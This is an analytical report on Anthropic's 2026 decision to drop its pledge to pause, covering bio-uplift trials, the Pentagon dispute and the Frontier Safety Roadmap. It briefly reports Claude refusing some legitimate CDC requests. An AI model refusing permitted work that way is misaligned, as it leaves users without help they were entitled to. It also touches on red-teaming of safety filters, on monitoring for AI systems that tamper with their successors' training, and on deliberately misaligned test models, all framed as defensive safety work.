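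All but the last are factual claims, and the first is hard to dispute. It is less certain than it seemed in February 2026 that rivals would carry on, because OpenAI paused some of its own training that August. But OpenAI was responding to dangers that it had discovered itself, so its pause is not evidence that one company's restraint leads others to hold back.

How much a pause hurts a company depends on how long it lasts. In November 2026, the month of its record stock offering, Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Karnofsky worried about a pause that might last for years and could well make a company lose its lead. A promise to pause for a limited time would avoid much of that harm.

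Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with version 3.0, gives the fullest defense of staying in the lead. Anthropic says it can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI, such as the life sciences, and work out how to make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It also believes policymakers take its warnings more seriously because it makes some of the world's most capable and widely used models. The point about cheap safety measures is the most convincing, because a rival will want to see that a measure works in a busy commercial product. But much of Anthropic's safety research would be useful wherever it was done.

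Anthropic adds that it doesn't want to preserve its position "at all costs". It says it considers the risks from its models low for now, but may have to rely more on this defense if they rise. This leaves a gap in the case for dropping the pledge, because the pledge was meant for models whose risks were not low. Anthropic has not yet argued in any detail that the benefits of its leadership would outweigh the danger from such a model.

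The last claim also involves a moral judgment that no forecast can settle. Mowshowitz finds somewhat persuasive the view that a company should not impose a material risk of extinction on the planet, whatever its rivals do.

Williams and Freund share the main practical objection, that a pause which set Anthropic back could itself warn others of the danger. Karnofsky replies that in early 2026 a lone pause would have looked like a false alarm and helped Anthropic's rivals recruit and raise money. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw. The comparison is plausible, but it also implies that a company in the lead should make that offer and say publicly what terms it would accept.

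Competition is a good reason not to promise an unlimited pause regardless of what rivals do. But the old policy's escape clause already covered the case of a reckless rival. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous level first. The new policy's only barrier to this is a promise to delay a highly capable model when Anthropic has a clear lead. Competition can justify following a reckless rival, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be free to go first.

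### The gray zone

Karnofsky uses the term "gray zone" for the uncertainty about whether models have become dangerous. In biology, quick tests can no longer settle this question. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent on a test of virology problems, on which human experts score about 22 percent. But a model can do well on such a test without being able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

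Anthropic tried to get better evidence by testing people instead of models. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards even though this was just short of the 2.8-fold increase it had set as the mark for them and every participant still made critical errors.

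However, writing a plan is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped, though even those without it did surprisingly well. It then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results six days before version 3.0 came out. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic,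 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 used only the internet.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main question was how many people would complete the middle three, which together represent the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

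Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three, which is no significant difference. But there were signs that AI helped with parts of the work:

- 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session the gap was wider, and it was significant.
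- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

The researchers then pooled the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

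The range is wide because few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would do so. With the low completion rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants may also not have got the most out of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyze, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since better models and more skilled users could change the outcome.

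Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6.

Even so, Righetti considers the trial very informative. It surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

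Anthropic's description of the results as ambiguous is fair but a little one-sided. The results are moderately good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence about later models or people with more training.

Experts also disagree about how to read the wider evidence. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security by putting too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put in writing. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. The research group Epoch AI raises the opposite concern, that existing tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that make some people skeptical of the danger.

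Real users' intentions can be just as hard to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked research that might have been aimed at biological weapons but could not tell whether the work was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, was more definite, calling them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI.

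The gray zone is therefore real, but it is a weak reason to drop the pledge, because the old policy treated doubtful models as dangerous. Also, the laboratory trial concerned help for amateurs, and Anthropic has kept its safeguards against that danger. The promises it dropped mainly concerned expert weapons programs and automated AI research. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, so the evidence from them may be even less clear.

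Anthropic could also pay for better evidence. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than 0.01% of the $30 billion it raised from investors in February 2026. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year, and says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff. He also thinks companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Anthropic could redesign its thresholds in these ways and still attach a promise to them.

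### The regulation that did not come

Anthropic says it knew from the start that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It hoped that by the time models became that capable, the danger would be clear to the world and governments would help. Instead, according to Anthropic, policymakers turned to competitiveness and economic growth, and safety made little progress at the federal level. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

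In the same announcement, Anthropic says that policies like its own helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. But it did not get a rule that would make every developer stop at the same point.

Critics object that Anthropic helped create the political climate it now cites. In comments on Karnofsky's essay, one reader accused Amodei of repeatedly disparaging a pause in public, and argued that leading developers have a responsibility to build political will for one. Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. When California considered SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding AI safety bill, the company published an analysis of its pros and cons. It later supported the state's current law, SB 53. Williams and Freund think that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than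 it has, though they acknowledge that this is politically difficult.

As part of its answer, Anthropic said in February that it would publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of rules that become stricter as the risk increases. Karnofsky also considered what regulators might learn from the rewrite. They might decide that Anthropic isn't serious about its advice to the industry, because it won't follow that advice alone, or that they can't leave safety to the companies. He thinks there is truth in both views.

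Taken alone, the political argument supports a narrower pledge. The lack of regulation puts a company that pauses alone at a greater disadvantage, since it can't count on a law to hold its rivals to the same limits after a year or two. That is a reason to limit how long the company promises to stop. But the lack of regulation doesn't make the models any safer, and without binding rules, a company's voluntary promises are most of the protection the public has.

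### Security that nobody can build yet

The feasibility argument starts from RAND's view that nobody can yet reach SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. Karnofsky thinks that if such hackers made a company's weights a top target, the company could not protect them and still develop AI quickly in the near term. He is also unsure whether anyone will learn how to make much more powerful systems reliably safe, so even perfect security might not be enough to end a pause.

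RAND's statement is about SL5, a higher standard than the one Anthropic most clearly gave up. Williams and Freund identify that one as SL4, which is now among the recommendations to the industry. Anthropic uses SL5 only to illustrate the scale of the challenge. SL4 may also be out of reach in the time available, as Karnofsky believes, but RAND's statement doesn't prove it.

The difficulty of building safeguards is also an odd reason, on its own, to drop a pledge to pause, because the pause was meant to last until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

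The argument is stronger if no company can build the safeguards alone, however much it spends. SL5 would probably require government help, so a company that had promised to wait for it might wait indefinitely while its rivals continued. This is the best reason to drop an open-ended pledge instead of revising it.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Dropping the pledge openly was more honest than doing that. Anthropic could also have set a demanding but achievable standard and promised to delay training for a fixed time if it fell short. Karnofsky prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and says he runs faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. But an achievable goal can still have a pause attached. Anthropic's delay in November, partly to improve the security of its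 weights, suggests that a limited pause is practical.

### Pressure to find that nothing is wrong

Karnofsky's distinctive argument is that the pledge made it harder for Anthropic to be honest with itself. He thought a forced pause would have badly damaged the company and done the public little good, which added to the pressure to conclude that a model had not reached the higher thresholds. Williams and Freund accept that this pressure was a perverse incentive and could have misled outsiders about the risk.

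It also affected planning. According to Karnofsky, staff preparing for ASL-4 could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. The work lost the urgency that had driven ASL-3, because nobody had a realistic way to finish it.

But any rule with a penalty tempts people to deny that they have broken it. A factory that must shut down when its emissions pass a limit has a reason to report low readings. The usual solution is to keep the limit and have someone else take the measurements.

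Karnofsky replies that outside review of AI companies is still experimental. A reviewer could publicly criticize Anthropic based on secret material, and Anthropic might be unable to answer without revealing the details. Clearly independent reviewers are also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the small AI safety community, and some employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. These are real problems, but they are a reason to develop outside review gradually, which Anthropic is also trying to do under the new policy.

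The first Risk Report was an early test of whether removing the penalty would solve the problem. In it, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had also seen some non-public material, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Removing the penalty was not enough to produce a convincing assessment, though the conclusion may still have been right and the weakness of the argument may have had nothing to do with commercial pressure.

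The distortion argument therefore supports having outsiders make the judgment, and perhaps making the consequences less drastic. It doesn't show that a company should face no automatic consequences when its models become dangerous.

### Three options, and some that are missing

Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done:

1. Keep the pledge and actually pause when the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
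2. Keep the pledge and use the escape clause when necessary. This would give the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
3. Drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures.

They prefer the third. They disliked the rewrite at first, especially the loss of the pledge, but became more positive as they studied the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. On balance, they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises the company won't keep. Mowshowitz, who is much more critical of Anthropic, agrees that admitting the change early was better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

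Part of this reasoning depends on a prediction about Anthropic's behavior. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the pledge was misleading and Anthropic should have withdrawn it. But their prediction would show that the pledge was a bad one only if Anthropic was unable to keep it, rather than unwilling.

The objection to the second option also applies to the new policy. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small, so it has a reason to underestimate that risk. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve a Risk Report in which this argument plays a major role.

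Anthropic could also have kept the old text until it had to choose between pausing and using the clause. Karnofsky doesn't think waiting would have been obviously wrong. He decided against it partly because the company would have had two incompatible plans, the old policy's requirements and the Roadmap's more achievable goals, and would have had to tell staff to follow the Roadmap. He also feared that a change at the last moment would look more like joining a race to the bottom, and he thought that moment might come soon.

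Anthropic could have replaced the old pledge with a smaller one, such as a promise to pause for a limited time or to let an outside body trigger a pause. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other firm promises, such as a minimum staff or budget for the Roadmap's goals. Anthropic's arguments don't rule out any of these.

### Could money explain it?

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of about $380 billion. Investors who pay that price expect rapid growth, and a promise that might stop new models for years would have put that growth at serious risk. Anthropic doesn't mention its investors or its dispute with the Pentagon in its announcement.

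Karnofsky is more open about commercial costs. He wants companies to get as much safety as they can for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks measures that burden companies heavily for little benefit provoke a backlash against safety work in general. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before this investment, so the funding round can't have started it. But Anthropic was already competing for customers and capital then, so commercial pressure could have influenced the decision throughout.

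This motive is hard to separate from the safety argument. Anthropic believes it can do the most good as a leading developer, and a leading developer needs enormous amounts of money. A company that sincerely believed this would protect its income, as would one that cared only about profit, and both would give much the same explanations.

Anthropic's behavior when safety costs it money is better evidence. It kept its biological filters even though they sometimes block harmless requests from paying customers, and in November it delayed training when no rule required it to. Both count against the view that money was the only reason. But in February the company dropped its pledge to pause, potentially its most expensive obligation, and many of the people involved had a financial interest in the result.

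## Did the Pentagon's ultimatum play a part?

Several news outlets linked the end of the pledge to pressure from the US military. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic denied that the two events were connected. The evidence mostly supports the denial, although the dispute may have affected the release date.

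### A contract with two exceptions

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time, and it had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

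The disagreement began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Anthropic also worried that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

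According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits. In an earlier decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Lin said the Pentagon's position was that it, not a private company, must decide which uses of its AI tools are safe.

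Relations got worse in January 2026. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American cites a Wall Street Journal report that the forces used Claude during the raid, through the defense contractor Palantir. The Pentagon later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the Maduro raid, though Amodei had assured officials that the company had no objection. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

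### From the meeting to the lawsuits

Scientific American reported that the Pentagon was threatening to call Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. Judge Lin's order and Hendrix (2026), in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, give the sequence of events that followed:

- **24 February.** Hegseth meets Amodei. He praises Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and calls Anthropic's concerns understandable, but says that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gives Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refuses, he will either apply the label or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.
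- **26 February.** Amodei refuses in a public statement, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wants.
- **27 February.** At 3:47 p.m., over an hour before the deadline, President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some others get six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announces the supply-chain designation and bars all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.
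- **4 March.** Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation. The same morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sends new contract language and writes, "I think we are very close here."
- **9 March.** Anthropic sues in federal courts in California and Washington, D.C.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, as Judge Lin later pointed out. Labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk would imply that the company was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act would imply that it was essential to national security.

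### Where the courts and the talks stand

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, which led to two court cases. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the federal ban and one of the designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found it entitled to a permanent injunction. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, and that the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

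Anthropic has so far lost the other case. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the 2-1 ruling. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this broader 2018 law if it can manipulate how its product works, whatever its motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

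On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open that month, and the second designation remained in force.

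Other parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. But on 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the second designation.

### The usage policy is a different document

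The contract dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with Claude. The RSP covers Anthropic's own conduct, and neither version 2.2 nor version 3.0 has a threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic could have agreed to everything the Pentagon asked for without changing the RSP, and the changes in version 3.0 met none of the Pentagon's requests.

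In his January memo, Hegseth objected to usage restrictions, calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). For the military, these constraints existed only in the contract. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

The government also complained about a different kind of restriction. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government one. Anthropic and the agency had nearly fixed the problem before the ultimatum. The refusals may have come from the biological filters that the RSP requires, but version 3.0 kept those filters.

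The military could still benefit from the end of the pledge, because a pause might have delayed a model it wanted. But in Judge Lin's account of the emails, the meeting and the draft contracts, the Pentagon asked for changes to the usage terms, not for a promise to keep training. If Anthropic meant version 3.0 to appease the Pentagon, it did not succeed, as Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" three days later.

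### Did the ultimatum cause the decision?

The ultimatum is very unlikely to have played a part, mainly because of the dates. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, five months before the $200 million agreement and well before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Kaplan told *TIME* that the company had discussed the change for nearly a year, which is roughly consistent with that timeline. METR also saw a draft before the release.

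The documents released with the new policy also took time to prepare. Karnofsky wrote that for each goal in the Roadmap, staff had asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it was achievable. Those consultations would be hard to finish in an afternoon. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) records that *TIME* posted its article, which included the Kaplan interview, at 3 p.m. Eastern on the day of Hegseth's meeting.

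A small detail in Karnofsky's essay also suggests that he wrote at least part of it earlier. He described the results of the large laboratory trial on biological risk as "forthcoming", but the researchers had published them six days before the essay came out.

The direct denials are weaker evidence. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reports that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the change had nothing to do with its negotiations with the Pentagon. Duffy and Eadicicco of CNN cite a source who called the two matters "separate and unrelated". But a company that had given in to a threat would have good reason to deny it. Karnofsky and Kaplan also work for Anthropic, though colleagues could more easily contradict a specific date than a general denial. METR's preview is the best outside evidence, but it shows only that a draft existed before the release, not when Anthropic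 made its final decision.

A weaker version of the claim is that the wider dispute, in which the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the fall of 2025, could have made Anthropic's leaders more willing to approve a draft they already had. No public evidence supports this, but the dates don't rule it out as firmly as they rule out the ultimatum itself.

### Did it affect the date?

The public record doesn't show whether the ultimatum played a part, and there is no public account of when Anthropic chose 24 February. It might have wanted to release unwelcome news while journalists were busy covering the Pentagon, or to appear flexible just before a difficult meeting. But it had an obvious reason to wait, since dropping a safety promise on the day of an ultimatum was bound to look like giving in.

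The simplest explanation for the timing is that Anthropic had already planned the release and did not postpone it. Karnofsky considered the change urgent and wished it had happened much faster. An interview with *TIME* published the same day also suggests the company had arranged the publicity in advance. If so, the coincidence came from Hegseth's timing as much as Anthropic's. Even if the ultimatum did affect the release date, that would mainly be a matter of publicity and would not mean the Pentagon had changed what the policy required.

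### Did both come from the same political climate?

This claim has the most support. Anthropic gave the political turn away from safety rules as a reason for the rewrite, and Hegseth's January memo also shows that turn. In its section on "responsible AI", Hegseth promises "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The administration was reluctant to regulate AI companies, and it also objected when one of them set its own limits.

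How closely the ultimatum and the policy change are connected depends partly on why the government punished Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disliked the company for supporting AI regulation, among other reasons. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court disagreed about the designation it was reviewing, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulation.

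But a shared political climate does not explain why Anthropic responded differently to the two kinds of pressure. It withdrew a promise about its own training, but two days later it refused to withdraw two limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, even though the government was threatening to stop doing business with it. Anthropic later estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The political climate also existed long before Hegseth set a deadline.

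The refusal is further evidence that money alone doesn't explain the end of the pledge, because Anthropic risked a lot of revenue over a restriction it cared about. But a company can lose its military customers and still lead the field, which would be much harder after a pause lasting years.

### How the press connected the two stories

Many headlines mentioned the policy change and the Pentagon dispute together. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a copy of the CNN story, adds "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* continues "Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense". Engadget went further. Its headline placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", and it wrote that the company "chose the same day" to drop the pledge, which implies the timing was deliberate.

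These headlines are accurate about the timing, and most do not directly claim that the Pentagon caused the change. Some articles were more careful than their headlines. One version of CNN's story said it was unclear whether the change was related to the meeting, and another included the source who said it was not. A news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026) correctly said that the dispute with the Pentagon was about the usage policy.

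Press coverage added to the confusion by using the phrase "safety guardrails" for two different things. Gizmodo used it for the limits on military use that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen, and Engadget used it for what Anthropic had lowered in the RSP. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand two days after he made it, but a reader who saw both articles could easily conclude that he had demanded weaker guardrails and Anthropic had agreed within hours.

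## What does the Frontier Safety Roadmap commit Anthropic to?

Anthropic has promised to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but has not promised to meet the goals in it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish the Roadmap, report whether it reaches each goal, and set new goals when it does. It can redact the public copy, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text. Version 3.4 still requires the Roadmap.

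Anthropic can miss or drop a goal without violating the policy. The main restriction on changes is that the company will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

### The goals

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the original wording of those it has since finished or changed, and the Roadmap of 19 October (Anthropic, 2026) lists the others.

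| Goal | First target date | Measure of success | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security: "moonshot" research | 1 April 2026 | Begin one to three projects and set a timeline for each | Met; follow-up goals "broadly achieved" |
| Security: improvements across the board | 1 July 2027 | Achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements | Open, with two areas added |
| Safeguards: data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finish an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | Met; no new goal |
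| Safeguards: automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Match or beat the outside bug bounty | Met early |
| Safeguards: automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Investigate misuse with little or no human involvement | Open |
| Alignment: upholding Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Keep the public text current, check training data and assess models systematically | Partly met, then retired |
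| Policy: proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Publish a set of ambitious proposals | Met; two new goals |
| Several areas: "eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to check them | Open |

The moonshot research aims to stop the world's best-resourced attackers from stealing or altering Anthropic's models. Anthropic chose two projects. The first is a small-scale trial of how the company would work under extreme security, for example on isolated networks, and how much this would slow people down. The second is a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that Anthropic could tell if an intruder had altered the model. The other security goal is to make many small improvements to ordinary defenses, because an attacker needs only one weak point.

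"Eyes on everything" means recording all critical AI development in one place and having AI search the records for signs of trouble, such as an employee stealing a model or an AI system tampering with the training of its successor.

Red-teaming means attacking your own defenses to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its filters. It wanted an internal method at least as good as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined, since teams working for a state might be better than any of them. For its goal on attack investigations, Anthropic wants a system that can find patterns across many users, because blocking individual answers may not stop a coordinated spying campaign. The system will first look for cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.

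Claude's constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. In an alignment assessment, the company compares a model's behavior with the constitution. It planned to add evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and to test the assessments on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic had to assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it publicly. But the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow temporary use inside the company before the assessment was complete, and usually would.

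The policy goal was to design the "regulatory ladder" that Anthropic had announced in February. On the lowest rung, where Anthropic places today's models, developers would have to be open about their work and accept basic oversight. More capable models would need stricter outside testing and incident reporting. At the top, the rules might resemble those for nuclear energy or finance.

Outsiders can check only some of these commitments. They can see whether Anthropic has published a policy proposal or a new constitution, but not whether the public constitution matches the one it trains on. The security work, central records and data retention report are all internal. Anthropic reasonably redacts some details to avoid helping attackers, but this leaves employees best placed to notice a grade that is too generous.

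### Embarrassment in place of a halt

Anthropic wants the Roadmap to be a "forcing function" that pushes people to finish work they might otherwise put off. It acknowledges that the goals require several parts of the company to cooperate, sometimes at a sacrifice, and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic modeled the Roadmap on its earlier ASL-3 work, but the main penalty for failure is now a bad public grade instead of a possible halt. Anthropic says it borrowed this approach partly from the transparency laws it has supported.

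Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a halt was what made the old policy effective. He says people at Anthropic never sacrificed every other aim to build safeguards. They made progress because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky expects the prospect of embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to preserve much of this pressure, though he admits a possible halt is a stronger incentive.

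Karnofsky thinks more realistic goals can make up for the difference, and compares this to a runner who goes faster chasing a personal record than a world record. When choosing the goals, staff asked when they might regret a promise, for example because the same effort would reduce risk more elsewhere. People inside Anthropic still disagreed about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, and Karnofsky calls this an open question.

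The comparison explains how to get the most work out of people, but not what should happen if their best work isn't good enough. A runner who misses a record harms nobody, but a company that has worked hard on its safeguards may still have a model it can't contain, and the Roadmap doesn't require it to wait.

### The record in 2026

Anthropic met its first two goals within six weeks, announcing on 2 April that it had started both moonshot projects and finished the data retention report. Both goals were preparatory steps, and Anthropic had been "highly confident" about meeting them.

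The report dealt with a conflict between safety and sales. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" so that they can trust it with sensitive information. But this makes misuse harder to detect, and Anthropic wanted better principles for deciding which customers should get it. The report was supposed to lead to further Roadmap goals, but on 5 May Anthropic decided not to set any. It said it had begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would put enough pressure on the people doing the work.

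The same day, Anthropic postponed part of the moonshot research. It had promised to finish the first phase of the extreme-security trial by 15 May, but moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader security improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the trial. It had listed the controls it would need, begun implementing them, and built prototype environments to measure the loss in productivity. It had mostly left out physical security, which was part of the original plan. Anthropic now expects to run some models in isolated environments soon, so the trial may have made it more optimistic.

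The other moonshot project went better. Anthropic built a prototype that checks during normal operation whether a model's output comes from the right weights. During this work, it began attaching digital signatures to all text its models produce or process internally. The signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic met the policy goal in June, ahead of the July deadline, by publishing the Advanced AI Framework, one of two proposals in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Publishing the framework was enough to meet the goal, whether or not any government acts on it. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wants Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. One condition for coverage is that a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. Anthropic (2026) says in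 the framework that it is more confident about some parts than others.

The most impressive result is the automated red-teaming, which Anthropic finished on 6 October, almost three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of succeeding. The test paired eight questions from bug bounties that ran between April and September with three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, for 24 combinations. In 23 of them, the automated system beat the best attack any human had submitted, and in the other it tied. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

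Anthropic had set the test in advance, so this is good evidence of success, but it isn't conclusive. The best single attack on each question doesn't measure how many different weaknesses people found, and Anthropic made the overall judgment itself. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account. The result also suggests that a well-funded attacker could build a similar system, so Anthropic will have to keep using its own system to improve the filters.

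### The goal that Anthropic retired

The alignment goal fell due on 1 October, and Anthropic removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October without marking it as met or missed. The parts had different results:

- **The public constitution.** Anthropic says it has kept this up to date. In July it changed the rule for doing so. Originally it had 90 days to publish an internal update, but now the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. It called this a clarification, but the public may have to wait longer for a change.
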